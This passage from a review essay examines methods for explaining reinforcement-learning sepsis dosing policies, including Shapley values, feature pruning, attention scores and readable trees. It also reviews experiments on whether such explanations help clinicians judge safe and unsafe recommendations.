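$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs and $v(C)$ is the dose when the policy knows only the inputs in $C$. In words: reveal the patient's measurements one after another, note how much the dose changes when input $i$ appears, and average that change over all possible orders.

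A policy needs a value for every input, so the analyst has to decide what to use for inputs treated as unknown. One option is to use the values of a baseline patient. For a baseline patient with a pressure of 80 and lactate of 1.0, the first policy above recommends a dose of 0. Substituting the real patient's pressure first adds 0.10 to the dose, and then substituting the lactate adds another 0.10. In the other order, the lactate adds 0.04 and the pressure 0.16. Averaged over the two orders, pressure contributes 0.13 and lactate 0.07, which add up to the recommended dose of 0.20.

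The result depends on the baseline:

| Baseline patient | Baseline dose | Credit to pressure | Credit to lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure 80, lactate 1.0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Pressure 60, lactate 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Pressure 80, lactate 5.0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0 |

For the same dose from the same policy, pressure is the main reason in one row, no reason in another, and the only reason in a third. All three rows are correct, because each compares the patient's dose with that of a different person, the baseline. A display of Shapley values is therefore incomplete if it doesn't name the baseline.

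Shapley values do work for the policy that needs only one of the two measurements. With the first baseline, pressure and lactate each get 0.10, whereas when each was changed alone, neither seemed to matter.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) explains that this division is attractive because it is the only one that satisfies four conditions: the credits add up to the whole difference, inputs that contribute equally get equal credit, inputs that contribute nothing get none, and the credits for a mixture of two policies are the same mixture of the two policies' credits.

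They also show that the credit each input gets depends heavily on how unknown inputs are treated. In their example, a car turns right at a junction where a sign gives a direction and a distance. If the car would choose at random without the direction, the direction gets all the credit. If the distance alone would also have made it turn right, the two share the credit equally, even though the car behaves identically in both cases when it sees the whole sign.

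Analysts can average over many patients instead of using one baseline patient. Suppose a policy ignores systolic pressure and gives a dose of 0.20 only when mean pressure is low. Mean pressure is low in half of all windows, and systolic pressure is low in exactly the same windows. If the analyst fills in unknown values from random patients, mean pressure gets a credit of 0.10 and systolic pressure gets 0, but some of the resulting patients are impossible. If the analyst uses only patients who match on the known values, the patients are realistic, but each pressure gets 0.05. The credit to systolic pressure, which the policy never uses, would mislead a doctor who wants to know which reading would change the dose. Beechey and colleagues mainly use matching patients.

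Another obstacle is that 48 inputs have about 281 trillion combinations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a common tool, SHAP, approximates the values by sampling a limited number of them. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes training a second model to predict the values for every state, which is faster, but that model's errors also need checking. The predicted values should add up to the right total, but a correct total doesn't show that each value is correct.

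In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) learned a policy for daily steroid doses from 3,070 patients in a newer version of the Boston database and tested it on 372 patients from other American hospitals. The policy uses 17 inputs to select one of ten dose categories. They applied SHAP to both the policy and the clinicians' decisions and found similar leading variables, including sex, heart rate, systolic pressure and respiratory rate. They rightly interpret the results as an explanation of the policy, not as evidence of what steroids do.

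The paper treats the shared variables as basic physiological indicators, but it isn't obvious why sex should be a leading reason for a steroid dose. It also interprets the influence of earlier steroid exposure, which isn't among the 17 inputs it lists. Steroids raise blood sugar, so if a day's glucose is paired with the same day's dose, some of the influence attributed to glucose may be an effect of the drug.

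### Exact probabilities for a sepsis policy

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) combined two ways of disturbing a policy's inputs with formal verification, which calculates the exact probability of an event in a given model. The model was the public sepsis benchmark that Choudhary and colleagues rebuilt from the AI Clinician's data. It had 716 patient states, one added starting state and 25 treatments.

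The analyst writes each question as a formula. For example,

$$P_{\max}(\lnot\,\text{high SOFA}\;\,\mathcal{U}\;\,\text{survived})$$

asks for the highest probability, under any policy, that a patient avoids states with a high SOFA score until survival. "High" here means the top quarter of values, and "low pressure" below means the bottom quarter.

| Query | Probability |
|---|---|
| Survival under the best possible policy | 87.5% |
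| Survival under the worst possible policy | 63.3% |
| Survival without ever entering a high-SOFA state, best policy | 46.7% |
| Reaching a low-pressure state, lowest under any policy | 52.7% |
| Trained policy: survival | 87.5% |
| Trained policy: survival without either drug at any time | 21.6% |
| Trained policy: maximum fluid without vasopressor at some time | 54.1% |
| Trained policy: maximum of both drugs at some time | 10.3% |

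The trained policy is a neural network with four layers of 512 units. Gross first trained it to copy the benchmark's best policy, then trained it further on 25,000 simulated patients while a safeguard replaced every inferior treatment with an optimal one. The policy achieves the best possible survival, but only in the benchmark. The survival probabilities are exact for the benchmark's model of patients, so they include all of that model's errors.

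Gross tested which of the network's 47 inputs it responds to most by feature pruning, which means setting the connections from one input at a time to zero and recalculating survival. Survival fell most when the input removed was the amount of intravenous fluid recently given. As a cross-check, Gross shuffled each input's values across states and measured how the choice of treatment changed. The same fluid input ranked first in 93.4 per cent of states. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the previous dose without properly accounting for the patient's condition, a weakness that its perfect survival score would have hidden.

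This is a valuable warning, but the evidence for that rule is incomplete because neither test shows whether a higher recent fluid dose raises or lowers the recommended one. Plotting the recommended dose against the recent one would show whether the policy tends to continue earlier dosing.

Fluid might also rank first because the network only ever receives 716 sets of measurements, one for each cluster centre. If the centres differ in their fluid values, the network could use that number largely to identify the cluster and output the treatment learned for it. Training several networks from different random starts, with the inputs rescaled in different ways, would show whether fluid always ranks first.

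Gross describes the fluid input as the dose from the previous four hours, but the corresponding variable in the AI Clinician's data covers the current window. If the benchmark kept the AI Clinician's definition, the network relies on the fluid dose it is supposed to choose, which is half of its decision.

Pruning also has a baseline problem, because cutting an input's connections has the same effect as always setting that input to zero. Zero is a normal value for fluid. For blood pressure, it means no circulation in the original units, but average blood pressure on a scale centred on the average. Beechey and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect a policy to treat a fixed placeholder as "unknown" unless it was trained with such placeholders.

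### Relevance scores and attention weights

Some policies use attention, a mechanism in neural networks that gives each piece of input a weight and combines the pieces accordingly. A large weight may not reveal the reason for a dose. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that attention weights are only a noisy guide to what matters for a network's output, so it uses a more elaborate score.

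The policy, trained on data from 19,633 patients with sepsis, recommends one of the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Its inputs are the patient's earlier states and doses, the desired outcome, and seven targets for the next four hours, most of them for a particular organ system. A clinician can set these targets, for instance to ask for better kidney function.

To score the inputs, the researchers go through the network layer by layer:

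$$\bar A=\text{mean over heads of }(\nabla A\odot A)^{+},\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

$A$ holds one layer's attention weights, and $\nabla A$ measures how much a small change in each weight would change the recommendation. The calculation multiplies the two, replaces negative results with zero and averages over the layer's parallel sets of weights, called heads. $R$ accumulates the relevance of each input across layers.

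In the paper's example patient, the second and third time steps had relatively high relevance for the fifth dose, and the liver target had the highest relevance of the seven targets. That target is a goal the user enters, but a doctor might easily misread its score as a sign that the patient's liver strongly influenced the dose. The method also can't show whether the target raised or lowered the dose, because it discards negative results.

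Abdul Rahman and colleagues report no test of whether the scores reflect how this policy computes a dose. A simple test would be to change the inputs with the highest scores, separately change an equal number with low scores, and compare how often the dose changes in each case. The doctor could do this for the liver target at the bedside by entering a different target.

*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) adds a written justification. Its system chooses no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or fluids and vasopressors together, but does not specify doses. A learned policy assigns attention weights to 30 inputs. In a plot for one patient, the weights on mean arterial pressure and fluid-related inputs are high when pressure is low.

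The learned policy doesn't always make the decision, though. Two other models, which predict treatments directly from the measurements, can override it when either predicts with enough confidence that the patient needs fluids or vasopressors. Of the windows in which clinicians gave only fluids, the learned policy identified 15 per cent and the whole system identified 60 per cent. At least three quarters of the system's correct fluids-only recommendations must therefore have come from an override, which the attention weights can't explain.

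After the system has chosen a treatment, a language model receives the patient's measurements, the choice and relevant passages from a library on sepsis, and writes a reason for the choice. In one of the two published examples, it justifies a vasopressor by citing persistent low blood pressure and high lactate. This reason is medically sound, but the language model is given no information about how the system chose. It would presumably write an equally fluent reason if the system had picked the treatment because of a faulty reading.

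A justification may leave out factors that influence the model's choice of treatment. Kumar and colleagues trained boosted trees, the same type as one of the overriding models, to predict the treatments. Ethnicity had a higher importance score than systolic pressure (117 against 105), although mean pressure scored 240. Neither sample justification mentions ethnicity, and a justification based on medical literature probably never would.

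The researchers call the justifications clinically sound but report no test of whether they reflect how the system chose the treatment. A useful test would give the language model a treatment that the system had not chosen for that patient. If the model produces a justification just as readily, its output shows only that a reason can be found for a treatment. The reported sampling temperature, which controls how random the wording is, is 4.7, but 1 or less is usual. Unless this is a misprint, it would also be worth checking whether repeated runs give the same reason for the same patient.

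### Policies built to be read

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, start from a readable model of what clinicians do and turn it into a policy. Because the present treatment predicts the next one so well, it can dominate an ordinary decision tree. They therefore train one tree to predict whether a patient switches treatment and another, using only the switches, to predict the new treatment. The probability of treatment $a$ for a patient in state $s$ is

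$$p(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}1-p_{\text{switch}}(s)&\text{if }a\text{ is the present treatment}\\ p_{\text{switch}}(s)\,q(a\mid s)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the second tree's prediction after excluding the present treatment. The simplest policy recommends the most probable treatment. A doctor can follow the branches to see which measurements led to it and at what values.

Under this rule, the policy can recommend no change even when most clinicians would make one. Suppose that 55 per cent of similar patients switch treatment, and 60 per cent of those who switch go to treatment B. Then B has a probability of 0.33 and the present treatment has a probability of 0.45, so the policy recommends no change.

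Matsson and colleagues tested the approach on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who had eight treatment options, and 11,482 patients with sepsis from the Boston database, with the usual 25. They measured how well each model predicted clinicians' choices by AUC:

| Model | Arthritis | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary tree | 0.920 | 0.869 |
| Switch tree and treatment tree | 0.928 | 0.860 |
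| The same, with a separate tree for the first decision | 0.949 | 0.868 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.918 | 0.881 |

In arthritis, the combined trees did better than the neural network. In sepsis, separating the decision to switch from the choice of treatment did not help. The paper describes this as unsurprising, because doctors adjust fluids and vasopressors continuously, while arthritis patients come for review every few months.

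With the same rewards as the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy that always recommends the most common treatment had an estimated value of 74.1, compared with 71.6 for the clinicians. Its effective sample size was 64 out of about 2,300 test patients. Four policies from reinforcement learning had estimates between 67 and 89, but their effective sample sizes were below 20. A policy that picked treatments at random had the highest estimate, 97.9, with an effective sample size of 1.6, so the high estimates for the learned policies deserve little trust.

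Letting the doctor choose among the three most common treatments raised the effective sample size to 629 and left the estimated value about the same, at 75.1, but the policy no longer recommends just one dose. These policies also standardize existing practice by design, so they can't recommend a treatment that clinicians rarely use, and they will repeat any mistake that most clinicians make.

### Should the policy be readable in the first place?

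Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the reasons for a decision should be readable from the model itself. An explanation that reproduced a model perfectly could replace it, she reasons, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one case in ten.

Dosing software can partly guard against misleading explanations by running both the policy and its surrogate for the patient at hand and withholding the explanation when their doses differ. But Rudin adds that a surrogate can match a model's outputs for different reasons. A model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record can look as if it uses race, because race is correlated with both. Similarly, a surrogate could reproduce every dose using systolic pressure when the policy uses mean pressure.

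Input-change tests avoid this objection because they only show what the policy does and aren't meant to replace it. But they cover only a few altered patients and leave the rest of the policy unexamined.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. She finds little difference between simple and complex methods when the data are tables of meaningful measurements. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on fixed data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct faults in the data and improve the predictions by much more than that. Sepsis data have had similar faults. If a decision tree had a branch that gives vasopressors when blood pressure is normal, someone might ask whether the readings were taken after the drug was given.

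The sepsis results partly support her. The neural network beat a single tree by only 0.012 in AUC, but Matsson and Johansson's ten-prototype model was five percentage points less accurate than a random forest. Both comparisons test how well models predict what clinicians do, so they don't show whether a neural network can find better doses than a readable policy.

There are reasonable arguments for using an opaque model. Rudin accepts that some field may need one, though she had not come across such a field. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that trees may sometimes fit the data less well than neural networks. Gross notes that the benchmark's exact best policy is tied to its numbered states, while a network can take any set of measurements as input and might extend to new patients. Gross also notes that computing an exact policy becomes infeasible for larger models. Gross adds that a network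 suits COOL-MC's explanation methods, but this is a weak reason to prefer a network to a table, which doesn't need those methods.

Readable policies also have limits. The AI Clinician's recommendations are already in a table, but readers can't tell from it which entries are based on a few lucky recoveries. A decision tree with hundreds of branches may be no easier to understand than a neural network. The case for readable policies in sepsis is still strong at present, because nobody has reliably shown that opaque policies choose better doses, and there is little else to justify the loss of transparency.

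### The methods side by side

| Method | Does it explain one dose? | Does it give direction? | Is it faithful to the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-forest ranking | No | No | Only as far as the forest imitates the policy |
| Similar past patients | By comparison with practice | Only whether the dose is above or below usual | Only if the policy computes the dose from them |
| Input-change test | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the alterations tried |
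| Shapley values | Yes | Yes, relative to the baseline | Yes if exact, under the chosen treatment of unknown inputs |
| Feature pruning | No, as used in COOL-MC | No | It measures an altered network |
| Permutation in each state | Yes, as a ranking | No | Yes, but often for impossible patients |
| Relevance scores | Yes | No | Untested on the sepsis policy |
| Attention weights | Yes, unless another model overrides | No | Untested |
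| Generated justification | It appears to | Usually | Untested, and written after the choice |
| Readable tree | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the tree is the policy |

An input-change test is easy enough to use as a check on most other explanation methods. If a heatmap or a written justification attributes a dose to lactate, the analyst can vary the lactate value, alone and together with related measurements. If no plausible value changes the dose, the policy probably did not respond to lactate.

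## Do these explanations help clinicians judge a recommendation?

There is little evidence that these explanations help clinicians judge a recommendation. Clinicians sometimes liked them, but in the experiments described below, listing important features hardly changed what clinicians prescribed, and nobody showed that it helped them reject bad advice.

An explanation can change the prescription, please the clinician, or help the clinician accept good advice and reject bad advice. Studies often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. Suppose a policy makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound and 20 are harmful. These invented figures show how many the doctors follow:

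| | Sound advice followed | Harmful advice followed | Total followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 54 |
| Persuasive explanation | 64 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 76 |
| Informative explanation | 52 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 54 |

If researchers counted only how often doctors followed the policy, the persuasive explanation would look successful, even though it doubles the number of harmful doses. The informative explanation would seem to have no effect, although it prevents four of the six harmful doses. Asking doctors which explanation they preferred wouldn't reliably identify the more helpful one either, because they can like an explanation that misleads them.

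### The same patients with four different displays

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a recommended dose influences doctors more when it comes with a list of important features. The team included three of the AI Clinician's developers. They recruited 86 intensive-care doctors (31 senior, 42 intermediate and 13 junior) with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each doctor reviewed 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour.

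The 24 patient scenarios came from the AI Clinician's training data. The researchers picked twelve by hand to cover different kinds of disagreement between the AI Clinician's doses and those clinicians had given. The doses of both drugs were similar in three scenarios, only the vasopressor dose in three, only the fluid dose in three, and neither in three. The researchers chose the other twelve by sorting all 17,083 patients into twelve clusters and taking one patient from near the centre of each. These patients were less ill but more typical than the hand-picked ones.

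Every doctor saw the patient's data in each case and worked with all four displays, on different patients:

- the data alone
- the data with a plot of the doses that clinicians had given to patients in the same AI Clinician cluster
- the data with the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the data with the recommended doses and the five top-ranked features

For each patient, half the doctors saw one display and half saw another, so the researchers could compare the doses prescribed for the same patient.

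The researchers built the feature list by ranking a patient's measurements according to how close each was to the average for the patient's cluster, not by using a random forest. They reasoned that the policy suits patients who are typical of their cluster. This ranking can put an irrelevant feature first. Suppose two clusters have the same average sodium, 140, but average blood pressures of 60 and 80. A patient with a sodium of 140 and a pressure of 65 belongs to the first cluster because of the pressure, but sodium ranks first because it matches the average exactly.

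The table shows how much doses differed from those of doctors who saw only the data. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large if the display had no effect.

| Added to the patient's data | Fluid (mL per hour) | p | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| Recommended doses | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
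| Recommended doses and five features | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The recommendation influenced the doctors, but the five features didn't noticeably add to its effect. Doctors took about the same time with the features as without them (83 and 79 seconds per case), so they probably didn't study the features at length. Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons: the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded, the explanations may have been too basic, or doctors may have quickly formed a habit of using or ignoring them. Several doctors commented that the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible, and they may have been right, given how the researchers chose the features.

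These shifts measure size, not direction, so 50 mL more and 50 mL less both count as 50 mL. Two groups of doctors looking at identical screens would still differ somewhat, so part of each shift is ordinary disagreement. The experiment also can't show whether the doctors' decisions improved, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients.

Doctors in training rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, and senior doctors rated it at 1.97. These ratings didn't correlate with how closely doctors followed the explained recommendations, which Nagendran and colleagues take as a reason to doubt self-reports. But a doctor who rejected a dose because the listed features made no sense might reasonably have found the list useful.

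### Are doctors more influenced by colleagues or by the model?

The plot of other doctors' doses resembles the comparison with similar patients that the AI Clinician's clusters make possible. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the model's advice influenced doctors more than their peers' doses did, because only the model's advice had a statistically significant effect. But a significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other, and the paper reports no direct test of the model against the peers. The average shifts were fairly similar, at 90 mL of fluid for the model and 70 mL for the peers, and 0.05 and 0.04 µg of vasopressor.

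The p-values for the 90 and 70 mL shifts, 0.002 and 0.872, are also surprisingly different. This may be because the tests took direction into account, and doctors who saw their peers' doses gave more to some patients and less to others, so the changes cancelled out.

The size of a shift also depends on how far the advice is from what the doctor would have done anyway. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, later used a measure that corrects for this:

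$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

Influence is 0 when the doctor ignores the advice and 1 when the doctor adopts it completely. Suppose a doctor would give 100 mL of fluid an hour, colleagues typically gave 140 and the model recommends 300. If the doctor goes up to 140 after seeing the colleagues' doses, the shift is 40 mL an hour and the influence is 1. If the doctor goes up to 180 after seeing the model's dose, the shift is twice as large, at 80 mL an hour, but the influence is only 0.4, meaning the doctor trusted the advice less.

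This matters for the 2023 results because the peers' doses were real ones from the database, and they differed in size from the AI Clinician's. The AI Clinician's advice was also shown as a single number for each drug, while the plot showed a range of doses, in which a doctor can find support for many different decisions.

No group saw the peers' doses and the recommendation together, although a hospital would probably show them that way. The doctors did rate how useful seeing both would be, and the average ratings were 2.98 for doctors in training and 2.39 for senior doctors, higher than for the feature explanations. These ratings are encouraging for comparisons with similar patients, but they don't show that doctors would make better decisions with them.

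The study did find that, with all three kinds of added information, doctors' prescriptions varied more when the doses shown were higher than the doctors would have given unaided, and less when the doses shown were lower. Showing doctors what others do therefore doesn't necessarily make practice more uniform.

### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Counting how many recommendations clinicians accept or reject may miss much of what they do with them. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found this in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, when they asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud. Fifteen were senior physicians, three were physicians in specialist training and six were advanced practice providers, who are non-physicians with authority to make treatment decisions. The clinicians used a version of the AI Clinician that the researchers had retrained on 18,143 patients from a newer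 edition of the Boston database.

Each clinician treated four real patients from the records. For each drug, they chose only whether to start or increase it, stop or decrease it, or leave it unchanged. The patients came in random order, but the displays always came in the same order:

1. No recommendation.
2. The recommendation as text.
3. The text with a chart of the five features that contributed most to assigning the patient to a cluster.
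4. The text with a bar chart of five possible treatments, ranked by the policy's estimated value and coloured by how often clinicians had given each to similar patients.

To make the feature chart, the researchers trained boosted trees to predict whether a patient belonged to a given cluster, then computed Shapley values.

Clinicians rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the feature chart than with text alone. They also said the chart raised their confidence more. Some of this could be familiarity, because everyone saw the text-only version first. But clinicians also rated cases more than a point harder with the treatment chart than without any recommendation.

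The clinicians' decisions changed much less than their ratings. They matched the recommendation for both drugs about 42 per cent of the time with every display that showed one, compared with 33 per cent when they saw no recommendation. With 24 decisions per display, the difference is roughly ten matches instead of eight, which could easily be chance. Some of the recommendations were also uncontroversial. The researchers had looked for cases in which the policy disagreed with past clinicians, but for two of the four patients its advice matched the majority choice of the study's senior physicians.

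The recordings revealed four ways of using the advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | The advice didn't affect any decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts of the advice and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | They followed a recommendation completely or not at all |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of every recommendation |

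One clinician in the largest group had no objection to a small dose of vasopressor, but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug only if the fluids hadn't worked within a couple of hours. A yes-or-no measure of acceptance can't represent this decision. Another agreed with the general plan and was glad to leave the exact amount of fluid to the software. Members of this group rated the advice more useful than the others did (4.6 against 2.8), but it did not influence half of their decisions.

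The feature chart sometimes raised questions that it couldn't resolve. One clinician asked why low blood urea nitrogen, a blood test related to kidney function, should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, and eventually rejected the advice. The chart explained only why the patient was assigned to a cluster, not why a treatment was recommended for that cluster. Another clinician had assumed that the advice depended on central venous pressure, which wasn't on the chart, and spent extra effort trying to guess what the advice was based on.

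Clinicians disagreed about whether it helped to see what others had done. Four found it reassuring. Three worried that it would lead beginners to copy common mistakes, and one of them said, "I'm highly suspect of what other people do." Another clinician had planned to restart vasopressors but switched to fluids after noticing that very few clinicians had restarted them in similar cases. Comparisons with past patients can change a decision, then, but we don't know whether this change was for the better. The chart also combined clinicians' choices with the policy's estimated values, so we can't separate their effects.

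Some people trusted the estimated values more than they should have. One clinician took a higher score to mean that patients had had better outcomes on that treatment, and decided to follow it. But confounding or a few lucky recoveries can also produce a high score, and a bar chart of the scores can't show whether they did.

### Deliberately wrong advice about antidepressants

To test whether explanations help people reject bad advice, researchers need cases in which they know the advice is bad. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, created such cases for depression. Five experienced specialists scored 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. The researchers wrote treatment recommendations, a third of them for drugs the specialists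 had scored 0. They showed these recommendations to 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, and told them that machine learning models had produced them.

Each clinician made 17 decisions, five without advice and twelve with it. Some of the advice came without an explanation, and some came with a placebo, a nearly uninformative statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The other explanations listed four features of the patient's history or gave relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

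Without advice, the clinicians' average score was 0.357. With advice, it depended on whether the advice was good:

| Explanation | Score with good advice | Score with bad advice | Rated usefulness of bad advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 3.38 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 3.36 |
| Four features | 0.397 | 0.262 | 3.48 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 | 3.36 |

Bad advice lowered the clinicians' average score significantly, from 0.357 to 0.299. Good advice raised it to 0.384, but this gain could have been due to chance. Across all decisions made with advice, the clinicians averaged 0.356, no better than on their own. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have scored 0.667.

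The lowest score in the table, 0.262, is for bad advice with a list of features, and it is significantly lower than the score without advice. It isn't significantly lower than the 0.298 for bad advice with no explanation, so the results don't show that listing features is more dangerous than giving no explanation. But they also give no sign that the list helped clinicians resist bad advice. Clinicians rated bad advice only slightly less useful than good advice (3.40 against 3.52), so their opinions of the advice didn't provide much warning either.

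Clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. An average over all users can therefore hide the fact that some trust the software too much and others hardly use it.

These results may not apply directly to sepsis. Choosing an antidepressant is less urgent than setting a vasopressor dose. The researchers also attributed each recommendation to a different model, so clinicians could not learn how reliable any one model was. A doctor who uses the same system every day might get better at recognizing its mistakes, or might stop checking its recommendations.

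### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

For sepsis, the closest test of unsafe advice is *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 38 physicians each treated six simulated patients in a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher acting as the nurse. They chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw advice they believed came from a model, and could then change their doses. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

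The researchers had invented all the advice. It was safe for four patients and unsafe for two, who would have been extremely overdosed or underdosed. One unsafe recommendation was a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

Physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the dose. A colleague would probably have stopped it, but the simulation didn't test that. The nurse also tried to change each physician's mind about one unsafe dose. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it.

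Physicians can reject a recommended dose and still be influenced by it. They changed their own vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 µg per kg per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. This is partly because the unsafe doses were so far from normal practice that moving even a small part of the way toward them could change the prescription considerably.

So the physicians could clearly tell safe advice from unsafe advice, but there is no evidence that the explanations were the reason. Everyone saw the same four kinds of explanation next to the advice:

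- how much better the policy rated its dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important features
- the three past cases with the most influence on training

Nobody saw the advice without the explanations. For each patient, the explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them carefully couldn't reveal which it was.

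The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, which are moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The screen with the advice received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, but almost all of the difference came from fixations on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. That difference could be chance, and the study had too few physicians to detect a modest effect. The physicians also did not look back at the monitor or chart more often after unsafe advice. They may have recognized the extreme doses at once and seen no need to investigate.

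The past cases resemble a comparison with similar patients. Physicians rated them the least useful of the four explanations, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. Yet relative to the space they took up, the past cases drew more attention than any other explanation, about six times as much as random looking would produce. The feature list drew about three times as much. The cases contained more text and took longer to read, so the extra attention may reflect effort rather than interest. The low rating doesn't show that doctors would dislike a plot of doses given to similar patients, because the cases with the most influence on a policy's training aren't necessarily those most similar to the current patient.

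Eye tracking can show whether people went back to the original evidence, though not what they concluded from it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-rays, points out that users' reports of trust and usefulness don't show whether they looked back at the evidence.

### How far the experiments apply to real wards

Doctors in these experiments lacked information they would have had at a bedside. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues mentioned wanting a further examination, such as a heart ultrasound or raising the patient's legs to see whether fluid would help. Some said they would examine the patient if the software disagreed with them. In practice, disagreement with a policy might therefore help simply by prompting another look, and an experiment with fixed data can't measure this benefit.

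The decisions were also unusually isolated. A doctor on a ward can give some fluid, watch the blood pressure for an hour and correct a poor dose, so one bad recommendation may do less harm there than it seems to in a simulation. But doctors on a ward are often tired, interrupted and short of time, so they may check advice less carefully. Festor and colleagues put no time pressure on their physicians. They also note that prescribing an exact hourly dose was artificial, because intensive-care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the dose.

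The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme. Physicians who reject a massive overdose may still accept a dose that is moderately too high, and a policy with subtle errors would produce many more moderate overdoses than massive ones. All three sepsis studies recruited doctors who were easy to reach, mostly through one hospital network or research group. These doctors may be more used to such software than doctors elsewhere.

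None of these experiments tested a global random-forest ranking of the kind researchers have published for learned policies, and the feature lists were all for individual patients. A doctor would learn even less about the dose in question from a global ranking, so there is no reason to expect it to work better, but this is a guess.

A better test would vary the advice and the explanation separately. Nagendran and colleagues outline one with six groups, in which safe and unsafe advice each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none. If good explanations helped, doctors who saw them would reject more unsafe doses than doctors who saw no explanation, without rejecting more safe ones. Adding groups that see the doses clinicians gave similar patients would test that comparison in the same way. For the results to be relevant to practice, the unsafe doses would need to be plausible enough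 for some doctors to accept, and a panel of specialists would need to agree on them beforehand.

### The American rule on independent review

In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January 2026, recommends that developers describe the method, data and validation in plain language and point out missing or unexpected patient data. In the agency's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because professionals are unlikely to have time for the review. Software that recommends vasopressor doses for patients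 in septic shock would therefore probably count as a device, however good its explanations were.
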